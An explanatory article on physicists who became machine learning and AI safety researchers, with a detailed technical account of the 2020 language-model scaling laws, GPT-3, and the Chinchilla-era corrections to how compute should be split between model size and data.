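# Physicists who became machine learning and AI safety researchers

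## Who moved from physics into AI, and the basic terms

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Most of its recent progress has come from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values. Since the late 2010s, many of the people who build and study these networks have come from physics, often with a doctorate and several years of research experience. Some founded companies that now train the most capable systems. Others went into interpretability, which tries to find out what a trained network computes internally, or into AI safety more broadly, which tries to keep such systems from doing harm.

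Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist for about fifteen years before he turned to AI around 2019. He studied at Stanford and Harvard, and his doctoral thesis was on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity inside a region of space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on its boundary. He became a professor at Johns Hopkins University in 2012 and worked on cosmology, dark matter, particle physics and quantum gravity, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, Ph.D*, a profile by one of his funders. In AI, he helped build the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, then co-founded a rival laboratory, Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*.

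Kaplan explained his move from physics to AI in a June 2025 talk to young founders (CEO Interviews, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, 2025). He said physics had begun to bore him a little because progress was slow. Friends kept telling him that AI was becoming important, though for a while he did not believe them. He began with what he called the dumbest possible question. Everyone in the 2010s said that big data mattered, so he wanted to know how big the data had to be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. The answers became the scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a language model will perform from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. In an earlier conversation, CEO Interviews' *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared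 Kaplan* (2023), he gave a further reason. He said AI researchers had a reputation for having promised too much in the 1960s and 1970s and had become wary of bold claims, but as a physicist he did not share that "collective trauma". His account may not be typical, since physicists who asked equally simple questions and learned nothing from them do not give such talks.

We need to settle whether the habits of physics helped or misled Kaplan and people like him, and on which problems. We also need to settle whether they are still outsiders to the field they joined. Kaplan is hard to classify. He gave his talk *Human Level AI by 2030* (2025) at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, under his Johns Hopkins physics affiliation, years after he had co-founded an AI company.

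### The people

Ten people wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which set out the laws, and at least four of them had physics doctorates. Kaplan led the research jointly with Sam McCandlish, who holds two physics degrees from Brandeis University. McCandlish (2012) listed string theory, gravity and the early universe among his interests in *Samuel Russel McCandlish*, a short profile from the year he entered Stanford. He was later a postdoctoral researcher at Boston University and a research lead at OpenAI, and then co-founded Anthropic, according to a company directory, The Org's *Sam McCandlish*. Tom Henighan ran the paper's experiments on LSTMs, an older type of network. Henighan says he earned a physics doctorate at Stanford, worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, and now works on interpretability at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who guided the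 project, wrote his Princeton doctorate on the collective behaviour of neural circuits, using statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from averages over its particles. He was at a medical school and Google before OpenAI, and is now Anthropic's chief executive, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*.

The other six authors wrote the optimised code for the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and assembled the training text. The physicists could therefore study their simple questions using their colleagues' very good code and data.

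Researchers outside Anthropic vary in how closely they are tied to physics. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the creation of ChatGPT, studied physics at Caltech but took his doctorate in computer science, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*. He therefore moved from physics into AI only in a loose sense. Misha Laskin trained in theoretical physics at Yale and Chicago, worked on reinforcement learning (training by reward) at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, and now runs Reflection, a company he co-founded to build openly available models, according to London Tech Week's *Misha Laskin*. Dan Roberts took a physics doctorate at MIT and wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, a book that applies the methods of theoretical physics to neural networks. He then joined OpenAI.

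In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, the hosts asked Roberts whether so many physicists had moved into AI because of coincidence, herd behaviour or some special aptitude, and he answered yes to all of them. He said physicists who left universities used to go into quantitative finance and later into data science, and machine learning was the next exciting place to go. He also thinks the work suits them, because theory and experiment follow each other quickly and the mathematics is familiar. If physicists mostly went where the money and the excitement were, their numbers in AI laboratories are poor evidence that their methods work.

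Max Tegmark stayed in academia. He took his doctorate in physics at Berkeley in 1994, won tenure at the University of Pennsylvania and moved to MIT in 2004, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*. He describes his research group as using tools from physics and information theory to turn "black-box neural networks into more understandable systems", because he would only trust a superintelligent machine whose good behaviour he could prove. Not everyone in the group is a physicist. Eric Michaud has a first degree in mathematics and wrote a physics doctorate under Tegmark between 2021 and 2025, entirely about neural networks. He was hardly a convert, since he had already done machine learning research in the summer of 2020 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group. Another of Tegmark's students, Subhash Kantamneni, was taking a master's in electrical engineering and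 computer science, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025). Surya Ganguli of Stanford went from a doctorate in string theory through theoretical neuroscience to a chair in applied physics, where he studies how biological and artificial networks learn, as Stanford Law School's *Surya Ganguli* outlines.

Several physicists moved into AI safety in mid-career. Adam Jermyn earned a physics degree at Caltech in 2015 and a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge in 2018, then held astrophysics posts until 2022. He now works at Anthropic and describes himself as a physicist who works on AI safety because he expects advanced AI to transform the world soon. His earlier papers cover stars, materials and living matter, and the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* identifies scaling relations as their common theme. Steven Byrnes earned his physics doctorate at Berkeley, did a postdoc at Harvard and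 worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory, on projects ranging from atomic clocks to navigation. Since March 2021 he has worked full time on the safety of artificial general intelligence, mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms.

All of these people train networks, study how they work or write technical work about them. A much larger group of physicists has opinions about AI without doing any of this. The Institute of Physics, the professional body for the UK and Ireland, surveyed 700 people in autumn 2024, nine-tenths of them its members. Ninety per cent thought that AI carries some risks, but only 14 per cent called themselves expert in at least one AI technology. People who answer a survey on AI are probably keener on it than most, so the share of experts among all physicists may be lower. The same person can also do research and comment publicly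 on AI. Tegmark publishes research on networks and has campaigned for a pause in AI training, but his research supports the campaign only where the two deal with the same question.

### An earlier generation

Physicists had worked on neural networks long before this. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of two-state units using mathematics from the Ising model, a standard model of magnets. Every state of the network has an energy, and each unit flips only when doing so lowers that energy, so the network eventually settles into a stable state. If the connections are chosen well, the stable states are stored memories, and a damaged pattern settles into the nearest intact one. Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators added random noise, which acts like temperature, to create the Boltzmann machine, a network that can learn the statistics of its examples. The physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund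 and Haim Sompolinsky then used the theory of disordered magnets to calculate that a Hopfield network of *n* units can hold about 0.14*n* random patterns before its recall collapses. By the 1990s other physicists were studying learning curves, which show how error falls as examples accumulate. Kaplan later studied a similar question in language models. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, although Hinton trained in psychology and artificial intelligence. Physicists also adopted AI methods for their own research, and the Institute of Physics dates the first use in particle physics to around 1990.

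### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In the web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens, and their models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. The models in the 2020 experiments had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest models today have trillions. Training consists of showing the model text and adjusting its parameters in small steps to improve its predictions.

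The *loss* is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers quote the average loss over many tokens of text that the model did not see in training. This average cannot fall to zero, because nobody's writing is wholly predictable.

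*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. To process one token, the model uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed. The standard training run in the 2020 paper took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens. A model with a billion parameters therefore needed around 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about nine petaflop-days. A petaflop-day, the unit the paper uses, is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

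### Power laws and straight lines

A *power law* is a relation of the form *y* = *a* × *x*ᵇ, where *b* is the *exponent*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *y* = log *a* + *b* × log *x*, the equation of a straight line with slope *b*. Researchers therefore plot such data on log-log axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten instead of adding a fixed amount.

Suppose three models, alike except in size, reach these losses (the numbers are invented):

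| Parameters | Loss | log₁₀ of parameters | log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 6 | 0.602 |
| 100 million | 2.80 | 8 | 0.447 |
| 10 billion | 1.96 | 10 | 0.292 |

Between the first two rows, the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.155 while the logarithm of the size rises by 2, so the slope is −0.155 / 2, or about −0.077. The slope between the last two rows is the same. The matching slopes are evidence for a power law, because a third point need not fall on the line through the first two. The slope of these invented data is close to the −0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size.

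A slope this shallow means that every hundredfold increase in size cuts the loss by 30 per cent, and that halving the loss takes a model about 7,700 times larger. The loss keeps falling as models grow, but further improvement becomes more and more expensive. If the relationship were exponential, each *added* million parameters would cut the loss by the same fraction, and the curve would bend sharply downward on log-log axes. Large sums of money therefore depended on the answer to Kaplan's question to his colleagues.

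The slope is also easier to get wrong than it looks. If the third loss had been 2.06 instead of 1.96, the last stretch would have a slope of −0.067, and the points would still look fairly straight. The forecast loss for a model a hundred times larger would then be about 1.52 instead of 1.37.

### Toy models and effective theories

Physicists seldom describe a system in full. A *toy model* is a deliberately simplified stand-in for a real system, small enough to understand completely. An *effective theory* keeps the few quantities that matter at one scale and ignores the finer detail. The ideal gas is an example of both.

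A litre of air holds about 10²² molecules, too many to track. A toy model treats them as points that do not attract one another and that bounce off the walls without losing energy. Suppose there are *n* molecules, each of mass *m*, in a cubic box of side *ℓ*. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed *v* gives it momentum 2*mv* and returns to the same wall after a time 2*ℓ*/*v*, so it exerts an average force of *mv*²/*ℓ*. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure *P*. Multiplying *P* by the volume *V* gives *n* times the average of *mv*². That average equals *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant, so *PV* = *nkT*, which is the ideal gas law.

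The law itself is the effective theory. It relates a few quantities that ordinary instruments can measure, and it holds for nearly any thin gas, whatever the molecules are. It fails at high pressure, where the molecules' size and their attraction to one another start to matter, and physicists know which terms to add to correct it. Usage is loose, and Roberts, in the interview with Sequoia Capital, calls the law itself a toy model, "ideal because it's wrong".

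In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that their scaling relations might be analogues of the ideal gas law, because the relations barely depend on the details of the network. They hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics". Physicists can derive the gas law from the behavior of molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues listed as a caveat that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws.

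Physicists in AI disagree about how much physics can help explain neural networks. Roberts thinks of a network's individual parameters as its molecules and expects that the methods of statistical physics can literally connect them to what the whole system does. Kaplan is more doubtful. Asked in 2025 which tools from physics help with interpretability, he said that the subject is a lot more like biology or neuroscience, except that researchers can measure everything in a network, according to a transcript from CEO Interviews.

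## How the 2020 scaling laws were fitted

Kaplan and colleagues answered his question about big data by training a large number of Transformers on the same collection of text, mostly changing one thing at a time, and looking for straight lines on log-log axes.

### The experiments

The researchers trained their models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept only links with a score of at least 3, guessing that readers had found those pages interesting or useful. This gave them 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million for testing. A standard training run of 131 billion tokens went through the remaining text about six times.

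They varied the number of parameters, the amount of training text (22 million to 23 billion tokens), the depth and width of the network, and the length of text the model could see at once. They also varied the *batch size*, the number of tokens the model processes before each update to its parameters.

Depth and width had very little effect on loss when the number of parameters was held roughly constant. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so Kaplan and colleagues left shape out of their equations. They had good evidence for this in Transformers, but it does not hold for every kind of network. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several newer designs whose computation grows more slowly with the length of the text, and found that the ratio of width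 to depth did matter.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding matrix out of their parameter counts because doing so gave cleaner laws. Every language model contains this matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Its size is 50,257 times the width of the network, while the rest of the network has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. A network with 2 layers and width 128 therefore has 6.4 million parameters in the table and about 390,000 others. In the 48-layer network, the table adds only 80 million to nearly 1.5 billion. Networks of different depths fell on different lines when the table was counted, and on a single line when it was left out.

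Physicists often look for the variable that makes measurements from different systems fall on a single curve, and take the match as a sign that they have found the right one. But Kaplan and colleagues chose their horizontal axis, the parameter count without the embedding table, after seeing the results, and another team could reasonably choose differently. According to Shen and colleagues, whose own curves fitted better without the table, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later included it. Shen's team left it out.

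### Three straight lines

For model size, Kaplan and colleagues trained networks almost to convergence on the full dataset and fitted this formula, where *N* is the number of parameters without the table:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

The large constant is the network size at which the formula gives a loss of 1. It depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left out of the fit one-layer networks and the largest networks, which had not finished converging, and reported that including them barely changed the numbers. The paper also tried other curves, such as a logarithm, which looked clearly worse.

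To measure the effect of data, they trained a single network of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text. They ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling, because a network then begins to overfit, improving on text it has already seen at the expense of new text. The loss was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095.

Compute was harder to fit, because the same amount of it can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. For each amount, Kaplan and colleagues found the lowest loss among their runs, and the line through those results had an exponent of 0.057. They then corrected for batch size, because nearly all the runs had used the same one, which was not the most efficient. In 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, working with the OpenAI team that trained agents to play the video game Dota, had worked out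 that each task has a critical batch size, above which extra tokens per step are increasingly wasted. Kaplan and colleagues used that theory to estimate how little compute each run could have used, and the exponent became 0.050. They recommended this second line for predictions, although it describes training runs they had not carried out.

| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after ten times as much | Growth needed to halve the loss |
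|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about 1 million times |

Each row assumes that the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The last column follows from the exponent alone, since halving the loss takes 2 to the power 1/*b* times as much of the quantity in that row. Small changes in the exponent therefore matter a lot. With the uncorrected exponent of 0.057, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million. Kaplan and colleagues also predicted the compute exponent from their other fits, got 0.054, and called this excellent agreement with 0.050. The two values do agree well as descriptions of their data, but they differ by a factor of almost three in the compute needed to halve the loss.

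The loss cannot keep halving, because it has a floor above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off eventually, though they saw no sign of this in their data. Shen and colleagues report that most later teams have added a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no model can remove.

### How to spend a budget

The most practical result concerned the division of a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as a sum of two terms, where *S* is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size:

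*L* = (*N*_c / *N*)^0.077 + (*S*_c / *S*)^0.76

The first term is the loss due to the model's finite size, and the second is the extra loss from stopping training early. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means fewer training steps, so the first term falls as the second rises. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the lowest loss, where the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about a tenth, of the first. Training should therefore stop when the loss is about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach.

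As the budget grows, the two terms have to shrink in step to keep that proportion, so the number of steps grows only as *N*^0.10, where *N* is the number of parameters. The critical batch size rises as the loss falls, roughly as *N*^0.37. The number of tokens is steps times batch size, so it grows as *N*^0.47. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows as *N*^1.47, and the best model size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.68. That figure comes from rounded exponents. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.71 for the same calculation, and 0.73 when they read the best size for each budget directly off their runs. With 0.73 for model size, the exponent for data is 0.27, because the two have to add up to 1.

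Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Most researchers at the time trained smaller models until they had nearly converged. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, trained for about an eighth as many steps, would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute.

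They also found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20 per cent more compute. Because quite different sizes give nearly the same loss, the ideal size is hard to locate, and run-to-run variation could shift the apparent best. The exponent of 0.73 was therefore less certain than the three straight lines.

### Physics in the method

Kaplan and colleagues reduced a system with up to 1.5 billion parameters to a handful of variables. They also used a physicist's way of guessing equations. To combine model size and data in one formula, they first listed what any such formula would have to do. Changing the vocabulary should only multiply the loss by a constant. With unlimited data, the formula should turn into the law for size, and with an unlimited model it should turn into the law for data. It should also have a well-behaved expansion in powers of 1/*D* when the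 amount of data *D* is large. They then wrote down a simple formula with these properties and four adjustable numbers:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(*N*_c / *N*)^(α_N/α_D) + *D*_c / *D*]^α_D

In the formula, α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data. It fitted very well except on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* acknowledges that the argument for the expansion was much weaker than the others, and gives the good fit as the main reason to believe the formula.

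The comparison with the ideal gas law came from the same way of thinking. But the gas law is backed by a theory, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without one for their own laws, it was difficult to know when to trust them. Zhao (2026) still warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining what causes it.

They also worried that a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They described this with the phrase "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions were behind it.

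### A contradiction in the equations

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that two of their laws conflict when extended far enough. To avoid overfitting, the amount of data has to grow as *N*^0.74, or compute to the power 0.54. But the most efficient use of compute increases data only as compute to the power of about 0.27. An efficiently trained model would therefore eventually overfit even if it read every page only once. This makes little sense, because a model that never sees the same text twice is always being tested on new text.

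The same problem appears in the loss. If data is the bottleneck and grows this slowly, the loss can fall only as compute to the power −0.03, but under the compute law it falls as compute to the power −0.05. Two power laws with different exponents must cross, and past the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Redoing the calculation with their rounded constants moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop-days and a loss of 1.5, which is within their margin.

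*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* concludes that the laws break down at the crossing or earlier. It also suggests, more boldly, that a model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats is roughly the unpredictability of language. At that loss, the next token is about as uncertain as a fair choice among five or six possibilities.

They labelled this a conjecture, and the evidence for it was thin. The two lines cross only because the efficient recipe uses so little data, and that recipe came from the least certain exponent in the paper. If data should grow about as fast as the model, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022, the lines have almost the same slope and the crossing is no longer meaningful.

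### What was already known

Kaplan asked AI researchers whether learning was exponential or followed a power law, a question others had studied for decades. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed a way to predict how well a classifier would do on a large database without training it on all the data. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and wanted to use computing time on the most promising classifiers. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted power laws to the performance of decision trees and used them to estimate how much data a tree would need. "Exponentially" was also a reasonable answer, since a review by Viering and Loog (2021), *The Shape of Learning Curves*, found support for both shapes.

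Power laws had appeared in machine learning before Kaplan's group fitted theirs in 2020. In the 1990s, *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, used ideas from physics to derive learning curves with power-law tails.

The closest forerunner came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, split large datasets into portions that roughly doubled in size, from 0.1 per cent upwards. They searched for the best model for each portion and plotted the error. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train neural networks). Power laws appeared in all four. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were much smaller:

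| Task | Exponent for data |
|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | 0.066 to 0.070 |
| Language modelling, by character | 0.094 |
| Translation | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | 0.296 to 0.299 |
| Image recognition | 0.309 to 0.350 |

Better network designs moved the line down without changing its slope. The exponent for characters is very close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for data, but probably by coincidence, because the Baidu team predicted characters instead of tokens and chose a new model size for each amount of data, while Kaplan and colleagues used one large network throughout.

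The two groups disagreed about how data and model size should grow together. In the Baidu experiments on words, the size of the best model grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.7, so a model ten times larger went with almost 30 times the data. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues gave only 5.5 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues noted the conflict but did not explain it. Different set-ups may account for part of it, since the Baidu team removed some of the usual safeguards against overfitting and Kaplan and colleagues kept one of them.

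Hestness and colleagues also described the flat stretch at the end of the curve, where the remaining error cannot be removed. When their largest language models drifted off the line, they attributed this to bad settings and tuned them until most of the gap closed. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the line harder to disprove, because any point that misses it can be treated as a reason to keep tuning. Kaplan and colleagues left their unconverged models out of a fit for a similar reason, though they checked that this made little difference.

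Dario Amodei, one of the physicists behind the 2020 paper, had been first author of Deep Speech 2, a 2016 study of speech recognition in which errors also fell as a power law in the amount of data. The 2020 paper added a power law for compute, a joint formula for model size and data, a rule for dividing a compute budget between the two, and a far wider range of model sizes, all for the kind of network that the field was about to focus on.

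### GPT-3

OpenAI made that bet within months. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also helped write *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Another group had recently argued against continuing to scale up, because doubling the size of the best models gained only 1.5 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

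Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to see whether the power law would hold. They followed the 2020 results in several ways. Because shape hardly affected the loss, they chose each network's depth and width to suit their hardware. They set their batch sizes using the earlier work on batch size, and they trained large models on comparatively little text, giving every model 300 billion tokens. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model used about the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters.

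The loss followed the predicted line for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with a slight departure at most. The largest model scored 76 per cent on LAMBADA without any examples, 8 points above the previous best, and 86 per cent with a few worked examples. Performance with examples often improved faster with model size than performance without them, a change that a smooth loss curve could hide. The largest model still did poorly on some tests, including one of whether one sentence follows from another, so a falling loss was a good guide to general improvement but not to any particular skill.

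GPT-3 came much closer to the contradiction than its designers might have expected. Kaplan and colleagues had described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, roughly a third of the 10⁴ petaflop-days where they had placed the crossing. For that budget, their constants give an efficient size of between 300 and 500 billion parameters, depending on the adjustment for batch size, so OpenAI built a smaller model than its own formula gives.

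*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3. One participant compared training a model at this scale to running a large particle accelerator, because both take many people with different skills. Several others expected the scaling trend to continue with much larger models.

DeepMind soon had reason to doubt that the power law would hold for larger models, at least in the same form. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its researchers plotted the loss of their own models against size. The points lay close to a straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher, their largest model at 280 billion, was noticeably off it. Gopher stayed on the line when tested on a collection of old books but missed it badly on a set of summaries. The researchers wrote that either Gopher had trained on too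 little text or the power law itself bends at that size.

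## What later work corrected in the fits

DeepMind's researchers suggested that Gopher missed the power law's prediction either because it had trained on too little text or because the power law bends at that size. Other researchers have since found evidence for both explanations. They also found mistakes in how Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best model size, and another mistake in the paper that corrected those estimates.

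### A floor under the line

The first correction came from Kaplan's own group at OpenAI, later in 2020. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, pictures paired with captions, and computer-generated maths problems. They fitted the loss with a power law plus a constant:

*L*(*x*) = *L*∞ + (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

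Here *x* is the number of parameters, the compute or, in a few cases, the amount of data. The constant *L*∞ is the floor on the loss, and the rest is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. Only the reducible loss forms a straight line on log-log axes.

Their smallest images were 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 tokens each, and the floor on the loss was 3.12 nats per token. Their formula gives a total loss of about 3.14 for a model with a billion parameters. A plot of total loss against model size would look flat by then, but the reducible loss, the part above the floor, still followed the power law. It was about 0.02 nats per token, or 4 nats per image.

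Henighan and colleagues kept the plain power law for text. They wrote that even GPT-3's results did not allow a meaningful estimate of the floor for language.

Leaving the floor out of a fit changes the exponent. If the loss is *E* + *k* × *C*^−γ, where *C* is compute and *E* is the floor, then the slope of the log-log plot at any point, ignoring the minus sign, is γ × (*L* − *E*)/*L*, which shrinks as the loss *L* nears the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) used a γ of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82 nats for text, which gives a slope of 0.070 at a loss of 3 but only 0.031 at a loss of 2.2. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.057 in 2020 without a floor. Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from a formula with a floor, using the 2020 paper's range of sizes and its way of counting compute. When they fitted a plain power law to these curves,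 they got 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 2020 result, because the curves are nearly straight on a log-log plot over that range.

### Equal growth of model and data

The larger correction concerned how to use a compute budget. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 runs had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for each budget in three ways.

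In one method, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, used the training curves to find which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a power law to those sizes. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.

Another method fixed the compute budget in advance. For each of nine budgets, they trained models of many sizes, using fewer tokens for larger models. The loss was high for the smallest and largest models and lowest in between. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best model size, which grew as the budget to the power 0.49.

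The remaining method fitted one formula to all the runs, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the floor, *A*/*N*^α is the loss due to the model's finite size, and *B*/*D*^β is the loss due to finite training. Compute, *C*, is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase *N* only by reducing *D*. The loss is lowest when a small percentage change in *N* lowers one term by as much as it raises the other, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) gives a best size proportional to *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the best size and the amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gives an exponent of 0.46.

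All three results were far below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. The advice diverges quickly as budgets grow. For 1,000 times the compute:

| | 2020 advice | 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | × 155 | × 32 |
| Training tokens | × 6.5 | × 32 |
| Tokens per parameter | ÷ 24 | unchanged |

In practice, the 2022 advice was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the amount of compute. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The constants in the 2020 paper had given 300 to 500 billion parameters for the same compute.

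Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a test with exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

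The result was convincing, but the experiment was imperfect. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different vocabulary and a different mix of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only this one pair of large models to compare. They also saw that the best model size grew a little more slowly than a power law at large compute budgets, so their advice might still favour models that are too large.

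### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 results were skewed by the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, lowering the rate over 131 billion tokens, and had taken many of their losses from partway through a run. A shorter run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 method made training on less text look worse than it was.

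Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this suspicion with more than 900 training runs on models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began with the main settings of the 2020 paper and corrected them one at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, and 1 is a perfect fit.

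| Settings | Exponent for model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also count the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Keep the learning rate constant, but tune it and the batch size for each model | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The first row is comparable with 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size to get 0.73.

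The final layer of a language model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the 2020 models, this layer used the same table of numbers as the embedding, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute figures. In the 2024 experiments, this omission understated compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and roughly 90 per cent for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need much less compute than they did, which made the estimates of the best model size too low at low compute. The effect faded at high compute, so the fitted line of best model size against compute was too steep.

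The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every model, 3,000 steps or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, this was about as long as the best training run, or longer, so small models had to use more tokens than they otherwise needed. As a result, the best number of tokens grew slowly as budgets rose, and the best model size grew quickly.

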